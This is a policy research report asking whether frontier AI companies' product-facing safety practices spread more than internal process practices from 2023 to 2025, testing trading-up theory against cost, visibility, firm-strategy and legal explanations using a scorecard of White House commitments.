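# Did frontier AI safety practices spread as trading-up theory predicts? Product and process practices from 2023 to 2025

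## The prediction and the six practices it is tested on

Trading-up theory, from political science, holds that rules about products, such as limits on car exhaust emissions, tend to spread from strict markets to lax ones and tighten as they spread, while rules about how a factory makes its products stay local or weaken. Between 2023 and 2025, frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of their time, adopted many safety practices. Some change or describe what the customer receives, while others concern what happens inside the company and can leave the product unchanged. Did the practices that reach the customer spread and tighten while adoption of the internal ones stayed patchy? If so, does the influence of strict markets explain this, or do cost, visibility, firm strategy and law explain it better?

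Companies have given more public evidence of keeping some safety promises than others, even when the promises were in the same document. Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies signed the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what each company had made public by the end of 2024 for evidence that it had kept its commitments. All the companies except Apple had stated which uses of their models are inappropriate, but only Anthropic had disclosed a programme against insider threats, meaning staff who might steal or leak a model.

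This contrast reflects what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company scored zero if the search did not find sufficient public evidence, and Wang and colleagues accept that a company may have security reasons for not disclosing how it guards its models. Some of the other fifteen may well run undisclosed insider programmes. The sixteen also include firms that largely do not develop models, so the group is wider than the frontier developers.

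### Product rules and process rules

A limit on a car's exhaust fumes is a product standard, because meeting it changes the car. The limits that came into force in the United States in 1987 and in the European Union in 1992 made manufacturers fit petrol cars with catalytic converters and sometimes rework the engine (Perkins and Neumayer 2010, *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?*). A limit on fumes from the car factory is a process standard, because it leaves the car unchanged, though it matters a good deal to people who live nearby and to the manufacturer's costs. Similarly, the legal scholar Richard Stewart, in *Environmental Regulation and International Competitiveness*, classes rules on pesticide residues in food as product regulation and rules on discharging waste water into a river as process regulation.

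David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, set out the trading-up claim in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. He argued that under certain circumstances trade strengthens consumer and environmental standards. He was answering critics of globalisation who expected a race to the bottom, in which governments weaken their rules to attract or keep business. He called the strengthening the California effect, after the state whose car rules other places ended up following. As he explained in WVTF's *The impact of California's environmental regulations ripples across the U.S* (2022), California's market is so large that a company that does not want to make two versions of its product might as well make every unit to California's standard. The effect can then reach governments. German carmakers already built cars for the stricter American market, and in the 1980s this strengthened their government's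 support for tighter limits across Europe.

There is also statistical evidence for the car case. In a large sample of developing countries, Perkins and Neumayer found that those exporting cars and parts to places with stricter emission limits tended to have stricter limits at home. This is what one would expect if Vogel is right, but the association doesn't establish that the exports caused the stricter limits.

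In the same year, the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf pointed out that the argument does not extend to process rules. Steel from a furnace that emits sulphur dioxide is indistinguishable from steel made with the most expensive emission controls, so a foreign producer does not need to adopt the stricter process rule to sell its steel. Vogel had himself acknowledged that his effect might be largely limited to product rules, as Vogel and Kagan note in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (2002). Later writers such as Holzinger and Knill (2004) repeated Scharpf's point that a race to the top is more likely for product standards. Trade law also favoured product rules. A country could refuse a car that broke its exhaust limit, but Stewart, writing in 1993, thought it probably illegal to refuse goods because the factory that made them polluted.

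The European Union offers a fairly direct comparison of product and process standards. Vogel and Kagan report Jonathan Golub's finding that common EU product standards, such as those for car emissions, settled near the level of the greenest member states. Common process standards often settled near the lowest common denominator, formalizing what most members already did.

The theory predicts that process rules will stay local or weaken, but the evidence for the first outcome is much stronger than for the second. Most of the scholars whom Vogel and Kagan survey found little sign that economic integration had forced governments to lower their standards, in environmental rules or elsewhere. Markets usually seem neither to spread process rules nor to weaken them. If AI companies' internal practices stayed uneven, that would therefore fit the theory well enough, but an outright retreat would need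 further explanation. Process rules also sometimes spread, contrary to the prediction. Lovely and Popp, in a study that Perkins and Neumayer review, found that developing countries more open to trade adopted process standards for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides earlier than others.

### From governments to companies

Vogel and Scharpf both wrote about rules that governments make. This report extends their argument to the voluntary practices of AI companies, with companies in place of countries, and the fit is loose in places. For most of the period, no border control could keep a model out of a market because its developer fell short of a rival's standard, so any pull towards stricter practice had to come from another source.

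An earlier paper, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applied this kind of theory to government regulation of AI by examining how far the EU's planned rules would shape the global market. The Brussels Effect is the legal scholar Anu Bradford's name for the EU's power to set rules for the rest of the world. The paper concerns how firms and other governments respond to a law, which is closer to Vogel's original case than a company's own policy is.

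Still, Vogel himself extended the California effect to voluntary standards. In *The Private Regulation of Global Corporate Conduct*, Vogel (2006) describes many of the codes of conduct that companies adopt under pressure from activists and consumers as "the privatization of the 'California effect'". He judged the codes' impact to be uneven and limited, though not negligible. In *Racing to the Bottom?*, Prakash and Potoski (2006) studied the adoption of ISO 14001, a voluntary standard for how a firm manages its effect on the environment, in 108 countries over seven years. They found that trade encouraged adoption where a country's major export markets had adopted the standard.

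These precedents both support and complicate the extension. Many of the codes Vogel discusses cover working conditions and pollution in supplier factories, and ISO 14001 covers management. These are all process matters, yet they spread. Vogel attributes this to the reputation that global brands stand to lose in rich consumer markets. If he is right, then where law plays no part, whether a practice concerns product or process may matter less than whether outsiders can see it. For AI companies these two distinctions largely overlap, so it is hard to tell which one explains the spread of a practice.

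### The six practices

Three of the six practices are product practices, which change or describe what the customer receives. One is a usage policy, a developer's published list of what customers may not do with its model, such as using it to design weapons. The policy does not alter the model, but it is part of the terms on which the customer gets it.

A content safeguard is training or filtering that makes a deployed model refuse or block harmful requests. For example, someone who asks for a nerve gas recipe gets a refusal, and anyone with an account can check whether this happens.

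A system card, which some firms call a model card, is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its capabilities, limits and safety tests. The companies that signed the White House commitments promised such a report for each significant new public release in scope, including the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Of the six practices, the system card is the closest to the border between product and process practices, because it describes the product partly by describing work done inside the company.

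The other three are process practices, which concern how a company trains, stores or uses a model and need not change what the customer receives. Weight security means protecting a model's weights, the numbers it has learned in training, from theft by outsiders or staff. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model without its developer. The signatories promised, among other things, to limit access to people whose job requires it. As with Scharpf's steel, the process does not change the product, so a well-secured model gives the customer the same answers as a poorly secured one.

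Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the developer's company, often before public release. For example, engineers might let a new model write and run code on the company's systems while customers still have the previous version. A rule about internal deployment would specify which tests the model must pass first, or who monitors it.

A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or deploying a model if stated conditions arise. For example, a company might promise to stop if its tests show that a model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon and the safeguards against this are not ready. Such a promise can keep a model from reaching customers, but it does not change the models that are released.

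Developers usually make promises about weight security and pausing in a safety framework, a published policy on how they will test for severe risks and what they will do at set danger thresholds. The framework does not count as a seventh practice because it is the document that commits a company to the practices.

The 2023 White House commitments covered these practices unevenly. They include reporting, inappropriate uses and the security of unreleased weights, but no rule for using a model inside the company and no promise to pause. Their detailed promises on testing and reporting apply to public releases. Some of the later difference between product and process practices may therefore come from what governments first asked for.

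### Dates and test period

- July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI make the first voluntary commitments to the White House.
- September 2023: eight more companies sign, among them Cohere, IBM and Nvidia; Apple follows in July 2024.
- 2024: companies make the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, with safety frameworks as the core component.
- 2025: the EU gets a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which developers can follow to show compliance with its AI Act, as *It's complicated* (2025) explains.
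- 29 September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53, the first state law in the United States specifically on frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.
- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect, as the law firm ZwillGen notes.

The years 2023 to 2025 are a reasonable test period because no law required most of what companies did in those years. If strict markets spread practices on their own, the effect should appear then. From January 2026, a developer that publishes a safety framework may only be complying with California's SB 53. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into accountability that the public can evaluate and the state can enforce. The events of 2026 are better used as a later check on whether voluntary practices last, and whether a practice that markets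 had not affected changes once a law covers it.

Regulation was still a factor in this period, however. The companies said in 2023 that they intended their commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, so regulation was already expected. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and the EU's code arrived before the period ended. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a coevolution between governments and companies, which seems fair. A company that tightened a policy late in 2025 may have been responding to its customers or preparing for the next year's rules, and we can't tell which from the date alone.

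### Two meanings of convergence

Firms can converge on a practice in form, meaning that most of them have it, or in stringency, meaning that those that have it apply it about equally strictly. The fifteen companies that stated inappropriate uses of their models had converged in form, but they may not have converged in stringency. Wang and colleagues would give the same point to a company that rules out a handful of plainly criminal uses and to one that also rules out political campaigning.

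Similar form is not enough to support trading-up theory, which claims that standards rise. Vogel and Kagan point out that a race in either direction is logically distinct from convergence, because some countries may change a lot while others hardly change, leaving them further apart than before. The same is true of companies. Adopting a standard may also change little in practice. Perkins and Neumayer cite a growing body of research in which private environmental codes did little or nothing for the environmental performance of the firms that joined them. Firms can also converge by lowering their standards, as they would if every developer that had promised to pause withdrew that promise.

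## What each explanation predicts, and how to tell them apart

Trading-up theory is based on decisions that firms make for their own profit. When a strict market passes a rule, each foreign firm that sells there decides whether to comply and, if it complies, whether to sell the compliant product elsewhere too. The theory's prediction about product and process rules follows from how firms make these decisions.

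### How a strict rule spreads

Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, argues that a foreign producer will comply with a market's rules when the benefits of access outweigh the cost of adjusting, so large, rich markets have the most influence. The EU's rules on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars affected Korean and Japanese manufacturers, which sold many cars in Europe, but had little effect on American manufacturers, which sold almost none there. For its rules to spread, a government also needs the staff and powers to enforce them and the political will to make them strict, and it must regulate something that can't easily move away. Consumers mostly stay where they are, so a firm can't escape a rule about what they buy by moving its headquarters. Capital moves more easily, so a government that taxes financial trades may lose them.

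Complying with a strict market's rules changes what a firm sells elsewhere only if the firm prefers to sell one version everywhere. Bradford calls production non-divisible when a firm can't legally, technically or economically keep different standards in different markets. Often the reason is that one production line costs less than two. Holzinger and Knill point out in *Competition and Cooperation in Environmental Policy* that carmakers also have to pay to license each version separately. They expect competition to make product rules stricter only if the saving from a common standard exceeds the extra cost of the strict one and the strict country can keep out goods that don't meet its standard.

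Buyers in the lax market may also pay more for the strict version if they can see that it is better. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* says that the EU's CE mark serves as a signal of quality in Australia and New Zealand. A firm that sells a worse version abroad can suffer for it, as Nestlé did when critics accused it of selling more hazardous products in some developing countries. But buyers often can't judge safety. Economists call a product a credence good if buyers don't know its quality even after using it. Sellers of such products compete on what buyers can perceive, such as price, and the more careful sellers may leave the market. The paper says that some AI systems are probably credence goods.

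A firm that spends on a cleaner process gets none of these rewards and, on Stewart's reading of trade law, its government probably can't shut out foreign rivals that save money by polluting. Countries also have less reason to agree on common process rules than on common product rules. Every country gains something from common product rules because differences between them obstruct trade, whereas differing process rules don't obstruct trade and give the lax country a cost advantage that it would like to keep. Stewart adds that checking what happens inside factories is far harder than checking what comes out of them.

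### A firm that sells in two markets

Suppose a firm sells 100,000 gas heaters a year in a strict country and 60,000 in a lax one, at a profit of $20 each. The strict country then limits how much carbon monoxide a heater may give off, and a cleaner burner adds $5 to the cost of each heater. The firm would lose $2 million a year by leaving the strict country but only $500,000 by complying there, so it complies.

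The firm could still legally sell the old heater in the lax country, which would save $5 on each of 60,000 heaters, or $300,000 a year. But making two versions would require a second production line and a second round of tests, which would cost $400,000 a year. The firm therefore sells the cleaner heater in both countries, and people in the lax country benefit from the other country's rule.

With 100,000 buyers in the lax country, the old heater would save $500,000, and the firm would make both versions. The strict rule would then stay local. Suppose, though, that buyers in the lax country would pay $2 more for a heater with a safety mark. The old heater now saves the firm only $3 apiece, or $300,000, and a single version is cheaper again. In general, the firm sells the strict version everywhere if

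F > (c − p) × q

where F is the yearly cost of keeping a second version, c is the extra cost per unit of the strict standard, p is the extra price that buyers in the lax market will pay for it, and q is the number of units sold in the lax market.

Now suppose the strict country regulates the fumes from heater factories instead. The firm has one factory in each country, each supplying the local market, and a filter adds $5 to the cost of every heater. The factory in the strict country has to fit one. Fitting one in the other factory would cost $300,000 a year. Heaters from the two factories are identical, so the firm can't save money by dropping a second version, and F is zero. Buyers can't tell the heaters apart, so p is zero as well. The condition becomes 0 > 5 × 60,000, which is false, and it would be false for a lax market of any size.

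The firm may also give the strict government a reason to relax its rule by threatening to move production. If shipping costs $3 per heater, the firm could save $200,000 a year, before the cost of moving, by making all its heaters in the lax country.

The result depends on two assumptions, however. Suppose that the strict country can refuse any heater from an unfiltered factory, and that the firm has only one factory. The firm can't filter the fumes from making only the heaters bound for the strict country, so it has to pay $5 on all 160,000 heaters, or $800,000, to keep a market worth $2 million. It will do so, and the process rule will spread regardless of how large a price difference buyers in the lax country fail to notice.

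### Why the prediction may reverse for AI

Frontier developers are much like the firm with one factory. A developer trains a model once, at great expense, and sells it in many countries. If a rule affects an early stage of development, serving two markets differently may require what Siegmann and Anderljung call "early forking", which means changing a basic feature early on and then maintaining two separate systems. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that training costs $200 million and that selling in a strict market requires $10 million of extra safety work during training. Training a second model without it would save $10 million but cost another $200 million, so no sensible developer would do it.

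A developer can put a filter that blocks certain requests outside the model, then switch it on for customers in one country and off for customers in another. The second version costs almost nothing, so F is close to zero and the strict market's rule may well not spread to other markets. Siegmann and Anderljung note that firms often offer products made specifically for the Chinese market.

This leads to nearly the opposite of the original prediction. If a large market made certain process practices a condition of sale, they might spread more easily than rules about what a model may tell its users. Bradford disputes the common view that the California effect largely doesn't apply to production standards. Her disagreement with Scharpf is smaller than it looks, because his steel example concerns rules for furnaces within a country, while her argument concerns rules for anyone who wants to sell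 there. Siegmann and Anderljung likewise thought that the EU's requirements on risk management and record-keeping, which mostly govern how a developer works, were among those most likely to spread. Their forecast is weak evidence for the argument, because it was tentative and made in 2022 about a draft law.

The six practices also differ in how easily a company can divide them by country, and the differences don't follow the line between product and process:

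- Weight security is hard to divide. A thief needs only one copy, so guarding the weights well in Europe is of little use if the same weights sit unguarded elsewhere.
- A company can't pause training for one country only. It can hold back a release in one country, so a promise to pause deployment is divisible.
- Internal deployment is awkward for any market to reach. A company can use one model for its own research and sell another, and a rule about the models it sells may miss the one it keeps.
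- A usage policy can vary by country at little cost.
- Refusals that a developer trains into the model go wherever the model goes, but separate filters need not.
- Once a company publishes a system card anywhere, people everywhere can read it.

Indivisibility can only spread requirements that already exist somewhere, though, and for most of 2023 to 2025 almost none did. The argument is therefore consistent with the uneven adoption of process practices in those years, but it implies that these practices should spread quickly once regulators in a large market require them and can check what happens inside laboratories abroad. The original trading-up theory gives no reason to expect this.

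### What tests in environmental policy found

In environmental policy, researchers can measure the strictness of many rules directly from a legal limit. Holzinger and Sommerer, in *'Race to the Bottom' or 'Race to Brussels'?* (2011), tracked 17 such limits in 24 mostly European countries from 1970 to 2005. Six were product standards, such as the lead content of petrol. Eight were process standards, such as sulphur dioxide from large combustion plants. The other three, which included recycling targets, did not directly affect trade. They recorded whether each change tightened or loosened a limit, and counted a country's first limit as a tightening. Of 918 changes, 865 were tightenings.

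Countries tightened process standards in 229 of 253 changes, or 91 per cent, and product standards in 550 of 569, or 97 per cent. Many of the exceptions did not really weaken regulation. Sixteen of the nineteen loosened product limits came from a new way of measuring nitrogen oxides from cars, and many of the loosened process limits came from eastern European countries replacing strict rules they had never enforced with more realistic ones. The two kinds of standard differed more in how often they changed, with about 95 changes per product standard and 32 per process standard. The tightening of process standards is evidence against the idea that competition weakens them, at least for these countries and pollutants.

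The average limits for the same standards look less encouraging, and they show that a practice can spread without becoming stricter. Holzinger and Sommerer report them in a follow-up paper, *Was verursacht die Aufwärtsspirale in der Umweltpolitik?* ("What causes the upward spiral in environmental policy?", 2012). Between 1980 and 2005, all six product limits became stricter on average, and the limit for lead in petrol fell from 0.38 to 0.01 grams per litre. The five process limits on industrial waste water became looser on average. The number of countries with a limit on lead in waste water rose from 8 to 17, while the average limit loosened from 0.34 to 0.51 milligrams per litre, probably in part because the newcomers set laxer limits.

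The limit on sulphur dioxide from combustion plants is also a process standard, but it tightened from an average of 1,625 milligrams per cubic metre in the two countries that had one in 1980 to 386 in 21 countries in 2005. The EU had regulated combustion plants since 1988 but had no common limits for the five waste-water standards. Law may therefore explain the contrast better than the distinction between product and process.

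Both articles use regressions to test which features of a country were associated with more frequent tightening. The ratio of trade to the size of the economy, the usual measure of exposure to competition, was not associated with it, even for product standards. In the 2011 article, a separate index of freedom to trade was associated with more tightening of product standards, though the association weakened when Holzinger and Sommerer controlled for other factors. According to the 2012 abstract, there was "no impact of economic competition, and a clear effect of international harmonisation", meaning common rules that countries adopt together. The claim about competition is slightly too strong, because the freedom-to-trade index still had a statistically significant association with tightening across all 17 standards.

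EU membership was more clearly associated with upward changes. Its coefficient in the 2011 article was 0.33, which in this kind of model means about 39 per cent more upward changes a year, other things being equal. The separate estimates for product and process standards were almost identical, at 0.304 and 0.305. The process estimate was not statistically significant because its standard error was about twice as large, so these figures don't show that EU membership mattered less for process standards. Joining international environmental agreements, however, was significantly associated with tighter process standards.

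Law alone may not explain the upward changes. An EU directive can oblige members to tighten a limit, so EU membership partly measures the outcome it is supposed to explain. Competition may also lead to the law, because firms and governments that fear laxer rivals can seek a common rule. This is the "race to Brussels" in the 2011 paper's title. In the 1980s a large German car company proposed to the country's environment minister that catalytic converters become the norm, provided that a directive required them across the EU. National rules also tended to spread before the EU acted. The number of countries in the study with a sulphur dioxide limit for combustion plants rose from 9 in 1983 to 14 in 1987, the year before the directive. Holzinger and Sommerer cite a finding by Sommerer that 42 per cent of the upward changes took place in countries outside the EU or concerned standards that the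 EU did not regulate.

EU law covered all six product standards in the data but only three of the eight process standards. This makes it hard to separate the effect of law from the effect of the type of standard, and the same problem arises with AI.

Holzinger and Knill separate product from process standards, but their paper is theoretical and does not test the difference statistically. They work through eight cases, which differ in the type of standard, the kind of common law and whether the law comes before or after competition. If competition comes first, it pushes product rules up and process rules down, and a later law then fixes each at roughly the level it has reached. If a law that sets one standard for everyone comes first, product and process rules end up at the same level. If the law sets only a minimum, they expect countries above the minimum to fall back to it, because those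 countries can no longer keep out goods that meet it and their own producers bear higher costs.

In frontier AI, competition came before common rules. If the same reasoning holds for companies, the laws of 2025 and 2026 would lock in weak process practices and draw the strictest developers down towards the legal minimum. This prediction deserves limited weight because the model assumes that a common rule settles near the average of the existing ones, but Holzinger and Knill describe an EU car standard that was as strict as anyone could conceive. Germany also kept limits for combustion plants that were stricter than the EU minimum.

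### What the rival explanations predict

Four explanations besides trading-up theory could produce much the same contrast between the product practices and the process practices.

One explanation is that developers adopt the practices that are easy to adopt. A usage policy takes some of the lawyers' time, while strong security for model weights gets in the way of staff every day. A pause commitment is unusual because it disrupts almost nothing until its conditions arise, and then perhaps a great deal.

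Developers may instead adopt the practices that outsiders can see. Explanations based on visibility and cost often make the same predictions, but they differ on pause commitments, because a company that withdraws one does so in public. Employees are also an audience, alongside customers. Siegmann and Anderljung note that workers at large technology companies have organised protests against their employers' decisions. Staff can also see security and internal deployment in a way that customers can't.

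The firm strategy explanation is about companies more than practices. A company that releases its weights for anyone to download has little to guard afterwards, and it can't keep a filter running on other people's computers. A company that markets itself on safety has a reason to be strict about all six practices.

Legal harmonisation holds that a practice spreads because governments require it or ask for it. For the years before there were laws, it predicts that practices covered by the 2023 White House commitments spread more than those the commitments left out.

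| Practice | Cost | Visibility | Firm strategy | Legal harmonisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Spreads, because a document is cheap | Spreads, because anyone can read it | Spreads, with bans that suit each firm's customers | Spreads after the 2023 commitments |
| Content safeguard | Basic refusals spread; expensive defences stay uneven | Spreads as far as ordinary users can test it | Stricter at firms that sell to cautious businesses | Uneven until a law requires it |
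| System card | Spreads, but expensive tests stay uneven | Spreads, with less effort on what readers can't check | Fuller at firms that sell on safety | Spreads after the 2023 commitments |
| Weight security | Uneven, because strong protection is expensive | Uneven, because outsiders can't see it | Strict at firms that keep their weights private | Spreads after the 2023 commitments |
| Internal deployment rule | Uneven, because checks delay research | Uneven, unless staff press for it | Depends on how far the firm relies on its own models | Uneven until a law requires it |
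| Pause commitment | Spreads as a promise, then weakens as its conditions come near | Spreads and lasts, because withdrawal is public | Appears at firms that sell on safety; goes when it threatens their position | Uneven until a law requires it |

Usage policies and system cards do little to distinguish the explanations, since all of them predict that these documents will spread. Weight security is more useful because it should have spread after 2023 if government requests drive adoption, whereas cost and visibility are both reasons for it to stay uneven. Pause commitments can distinguish cost from visibility, but only if we follow the same promise long enough to see whether the developer keeps it once doing so becomes expensive.

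Timing and strictness also help distinguish the explanations. If law is responsible, changes should cluster around the dates of new laws, allowing for companies that prepare early, and should appear in the practices those laws cover. If firm strategy is responsible, the same few companies should be strict across most of the rows. Trading-up theory predicts that product practices will become stricter, whereas the cost and visibility explanation is consistent with every company publishing only a short system card.

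### How much six practices can show

Suppose that three of the six practices converge and three don't. There are 20 ways to choose three practices from six, and only one consists of the three product practices. If convergence were unrelated to the type of practice, and every set of three were equally likely, the predicted pattern would appear one time in 20. That 5% probability is the conventional threshold for statistical significance, so the pattern may look like respectable evidence.

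These six practices were listed because people had already noticed that three seemed to have converged and three had not. The split between product and process practices would be better evidence that type matters if someone had drawn up the list before looking at what companies did. Suppose there were twelve safety practices, six product and six process, and three of each type had converged. Type and convergence would be unrelated, but anyone who picked the three product practices that converged and the three process practices that didn't would still find a perfect pattern.

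The calculation also assumes the six practices are independent, but companies often promised several of them in the same document. If the product practices moved as one block and the process practices as another, there would be only two cases, and the chance of the predicted one converging would be one in two.

A good deal also depends on classifying the system card as a product practice, which is a fairly close call. If it counted as a process practice, both product practices and one of the four process practices would have converged. If three of the six practices were picked at random, both product practices would be among them in 4 cases out of 20, or one in five.

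Even a genuine one-in-20 result would not favour trading-up theory over its rivals, because sorting the practices by whether customers can observe them would split them in much the same way. Telling the explanations apart requires adding product practices that outsiders can't see and process practices that they can, rather than more of the two kinds already included.

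## What the scorecards of public disclosure show

The six practices are a weak test of trading-up theory, partly because people listed them after noticing the pattern. The thirty promises that Wang and colleagues scored avoid much of this problem, because each is taken verbatim from the 2023 White House commitments and the researchers were not testing a theory about product and process rules. Sorting all thirty by type gives a broader test. However, the scorecard covers a single date, so it can show which practices companies had documented but not whether those practices were spreading or tightening.

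### How the scoring worked

Wang and colleagues split the eight White House commitments into 30 indicators, each of which a company either meets or doesn't. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company has security controls specifically for the weights, whether it runs a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. With 16 signatories, this made 480 scores. If an indicator concerned a particular model, Wang and colleagues scored the company's flagship at the end of 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 or Meta's Llama 3.3.

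The researchers accepted only a company's own published documents as evidence, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They read blog posts, technical reports, model cards and policies, and used an AI search tool to look for documents they had missed. Two of them independently scored each company on each indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6 per cent, and the whole team discussed the other 117 until it agreed on a score for each.

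Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, which is a little generous. Two people who each gave points at random to half the pairs would agree about half the time, so the scorers were roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The researchers attribute the disagreement mostly to the vague wording of the commitments. A difference of one or two companies on a single indicator shouldn't be given much weight.

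### Results by commitment

The averages below come from adding up the individual scores, all of which the researchers also published. The last column covers the six companies that were members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, at the end of 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

| Commitment | Indicators | All 16 companies | Six Forum members |
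|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92.2% | 100% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64.3% | 81.0% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 54.7% | 75.0% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 51.6% | 83.3% |
| Red-teaming (adversarial testing) | 3 | 35.4% | 66.7% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35.4% | 50.0% |
| Third-party reporting of flaws | 2 | 34.4% | 75.0% |
| Model weight security | 3 | 16.7% | 44.4% |

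Companies scored highest on methods of marking or tracing AI-generated images and audio, but that score overstates their performance. Half of them received all four points automatically because their flagship models produce neither images nor audio. Without the automatic points, the average was 83.9 per cent (26 of a possible 31 points), still higher than for any other commitment.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, 15 described inappropriate uses, and 12 described their models' limitations. Only five published safety evaluations that covered severe risks, such as help with chemical or biological weapons. Two showed that their red-teaming covered every kind of risk named in the commitments. One earned the point for an insider threat programme, and none earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

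The White House asked for all of these things in the same document. If a government request were enough to spread a practice, the scores should be much closer together. The request may have helped, but something else must explain why companies documented some promises so much more often than others.

Scores also varied widely between companies. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, while Apple met four. The six Forum members averaged 74.4 per cent and the other ten companies 39.0 per cent. The paper's text reports 83.3 per cent for Anthropic and Microsoft, the same as OpenAI, and 80 per cent for Google. The individual scores give 80.0 per cent for Anthropic, 73.3 per cent for Microsoft and 76.7 per cent for Google, and only these lower figures are consistent with the paper's average for Forum members.

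For weight security, the published paper prints two averages, 16.7 and 22.9 per cent. With 16 companies and three indicators there are 48 points to earn. Wang and colleagues report that 11 companies scored zero and that none scored above 66.7 per cent, or two points out of three. The remaining five companies could therefore have earned at most

5 × 2 = 10 points, and 10 ÷ 48 = 20.8%.

An average of 22.9 per cent would require 11 points, which is inconsistent with the other statements. An average of 16.7 per cent requires eight points, which is consistent with them, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two each and Amazon and Google earned one each. The three extra points in the higher figure come from Palantir. The appendix gives Palantir full marks by default because it doesn't appear to develop frontier models, but the text lists it among the companies with zero. All the averages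 here use zero for Palantir.

### Sorting the indicators into product and process

Ten of the thirty indicators are product practices. Seven are the public reporting indicators, which cover most of what goes into a system card or usage policy. Two more cover watermarks or similar marks, one for audio and one for images, and the last covers tools for checking whether a company's model made a given piece of content.

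Nine are process practices: three on red-teaming, three on weight security, two on bounties for people who report flaws, and one on whether the company gives its trust and safety team enough resources and authority. The remaining eleven are neither product nor process practices. They include sharing information with governments and rivals, publishing safety research, and training workers to use AI.

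Across all 16 companies, the product indicators average 72.5 per cent (116 points out of 160) and the process indicators 26.4 per cent (38 out of 144). The remaining indicators, which are neither product nor process, average 55.7 per cent. For the six Forum members, the averages are 86.7 per cent for product, 55.6 per cent for process and 78.8 per cent for the remaining indicators. Product scores are higher than process scores, as trading-up theory predicts, but the gap is smaller among the Forum members, the companies that matter most here, at 31 percentage points compared with 46 across all 16 companies.

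Some indicators are hard to classify as product or process practices. A bounty doesn't change the product, but unlike server security, it is a public offer. A report of safety tests describes the model to customers, but it also describes the company's internal work. Information sharing and safety research could count as process practices under a broad definition. The next table shows the results when these indicators are reclassified.

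| Sorting | All 16: product | All 16: process | Six members: product | Six members: process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 72.5% | 26.4% | 86.7% | 55.6% |
| Automatic watermarking points removed | 67.4% | 26.4% | 85.7% | 55.6% |
| Bounties counted as product | 66.1% | 24.1% | 84.7% | 50.0% |
| Reports of test results and societal risks counted as process | 88.4% | 28.6% | 95.2% | 58.3% |
| All reporting except inappropriate uses counted as process | 92.2% | 39.6% | 100% | 64.4% |
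| Weight security left out | 72.5% | 31.3% | 86.7% | 61.1% |
| Several choices that narrow the gap, combined | 57.6% | 37.5% | 79.6% | 65.3% |

The last row leaves out watermarking, counts bounties as product, and counts information sharing and safety research as process. The product indicators still lead by 20 points for all the companies and by 14 for the Forum members. The result doesn't depend on any one doubtful case or on weight security, where companies have the best reason not to disclose their practices.

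Scores differ widely within the product group, however. Four of the reporting indicators cover what a model can do, what it can't do, and what customers should and shouldn't use it for, and these average 85.9 per cent. The other three cover safety evaluations, societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. They average 35.4 per cent, the same as the three indicators on red-teaming itself. Among the Forum members, both groups of three average 66.7 per cent.

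Trading-up theory doesn't obviously explain this, since a test result published in a system card is as much a product practice as a list of capabilities is. A better explanation is that companies have to pay specialists to test whether a model helps with biological weapons, and the results may be embarrassing. The exact match between the averages is partly luck. The two sets of indicators also aren't independent, because a company that publishes its red-teaming results also reveals that it does red-teaming.

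### What a zero means

The biggest problem with this comparison is that a zero means different things for different practices. Public reporting was the only commitment in which the companies promised to publish anything, so a company that hasn't published its safety evaluations has not met that indicator. A company can keep its other commitments without publishing anything and still score zero.

The method could show a wide gap between product and process practices even if there were no gap in what companies did. If every company had kept every promise but published only what it had promised to publish, the reporting indicators would average 100 per cent and the weight security indicators would average zero.

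Some of the zeros show how this can happen. Inflection said it restricted access to its data and code, but earned no point because it didn't mention weights. Salesforce sells insider threat detection to its customers, but hadn't clearly said that it applied such a programme to its own AI systems. It probably does something similar internally, but the researchers could hardly award a point on that basis.

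The six Forum members have 24 zeros among their 54 process scores. For the process average to match the product average, at least 17 of those zeros would have to be cases where a company follows a practice but does not disclose it. Ten of the zeros concern weight security. If all six companies in fact did everything they promised to protect their weights, the process average would rise from 55.6 to 74.1 per cent.

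Another three zeros arise because the scorecard splits one promise on bounties into two indicators. Companies promised either to set up a new bounty scheme or to include AI systems in an existing one, and all six Forum members had done one or the other. Giving them the three missing points would bring the average to 79.6 per cent, only seven points below the average for product practices.

This is the most generous reading, and nobody outside the companies can check its assumption about weights. If it is right, most of the gap among frontier developers could be a gap in disclosure. The remaining eleven zeros are harder to explain this way. Five are for not showing that the trust and safety team has enough resources and authority, and six concern red-teaming by outsiders or the range of risks tested. Google, for instance, described red-teaming for many kinds of risk but not for the effects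 of letting a model use tools.

Points can also mislead. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each earned the point for external red-teaming by taking part in one event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. Cohere earned the point for reporting limitations by listing the languages its model supports. OpenAI described several safety challenges in its system card for o1 but did not earn the limitations point, because the scorers wanted a comprehensive account of the model's limitations.

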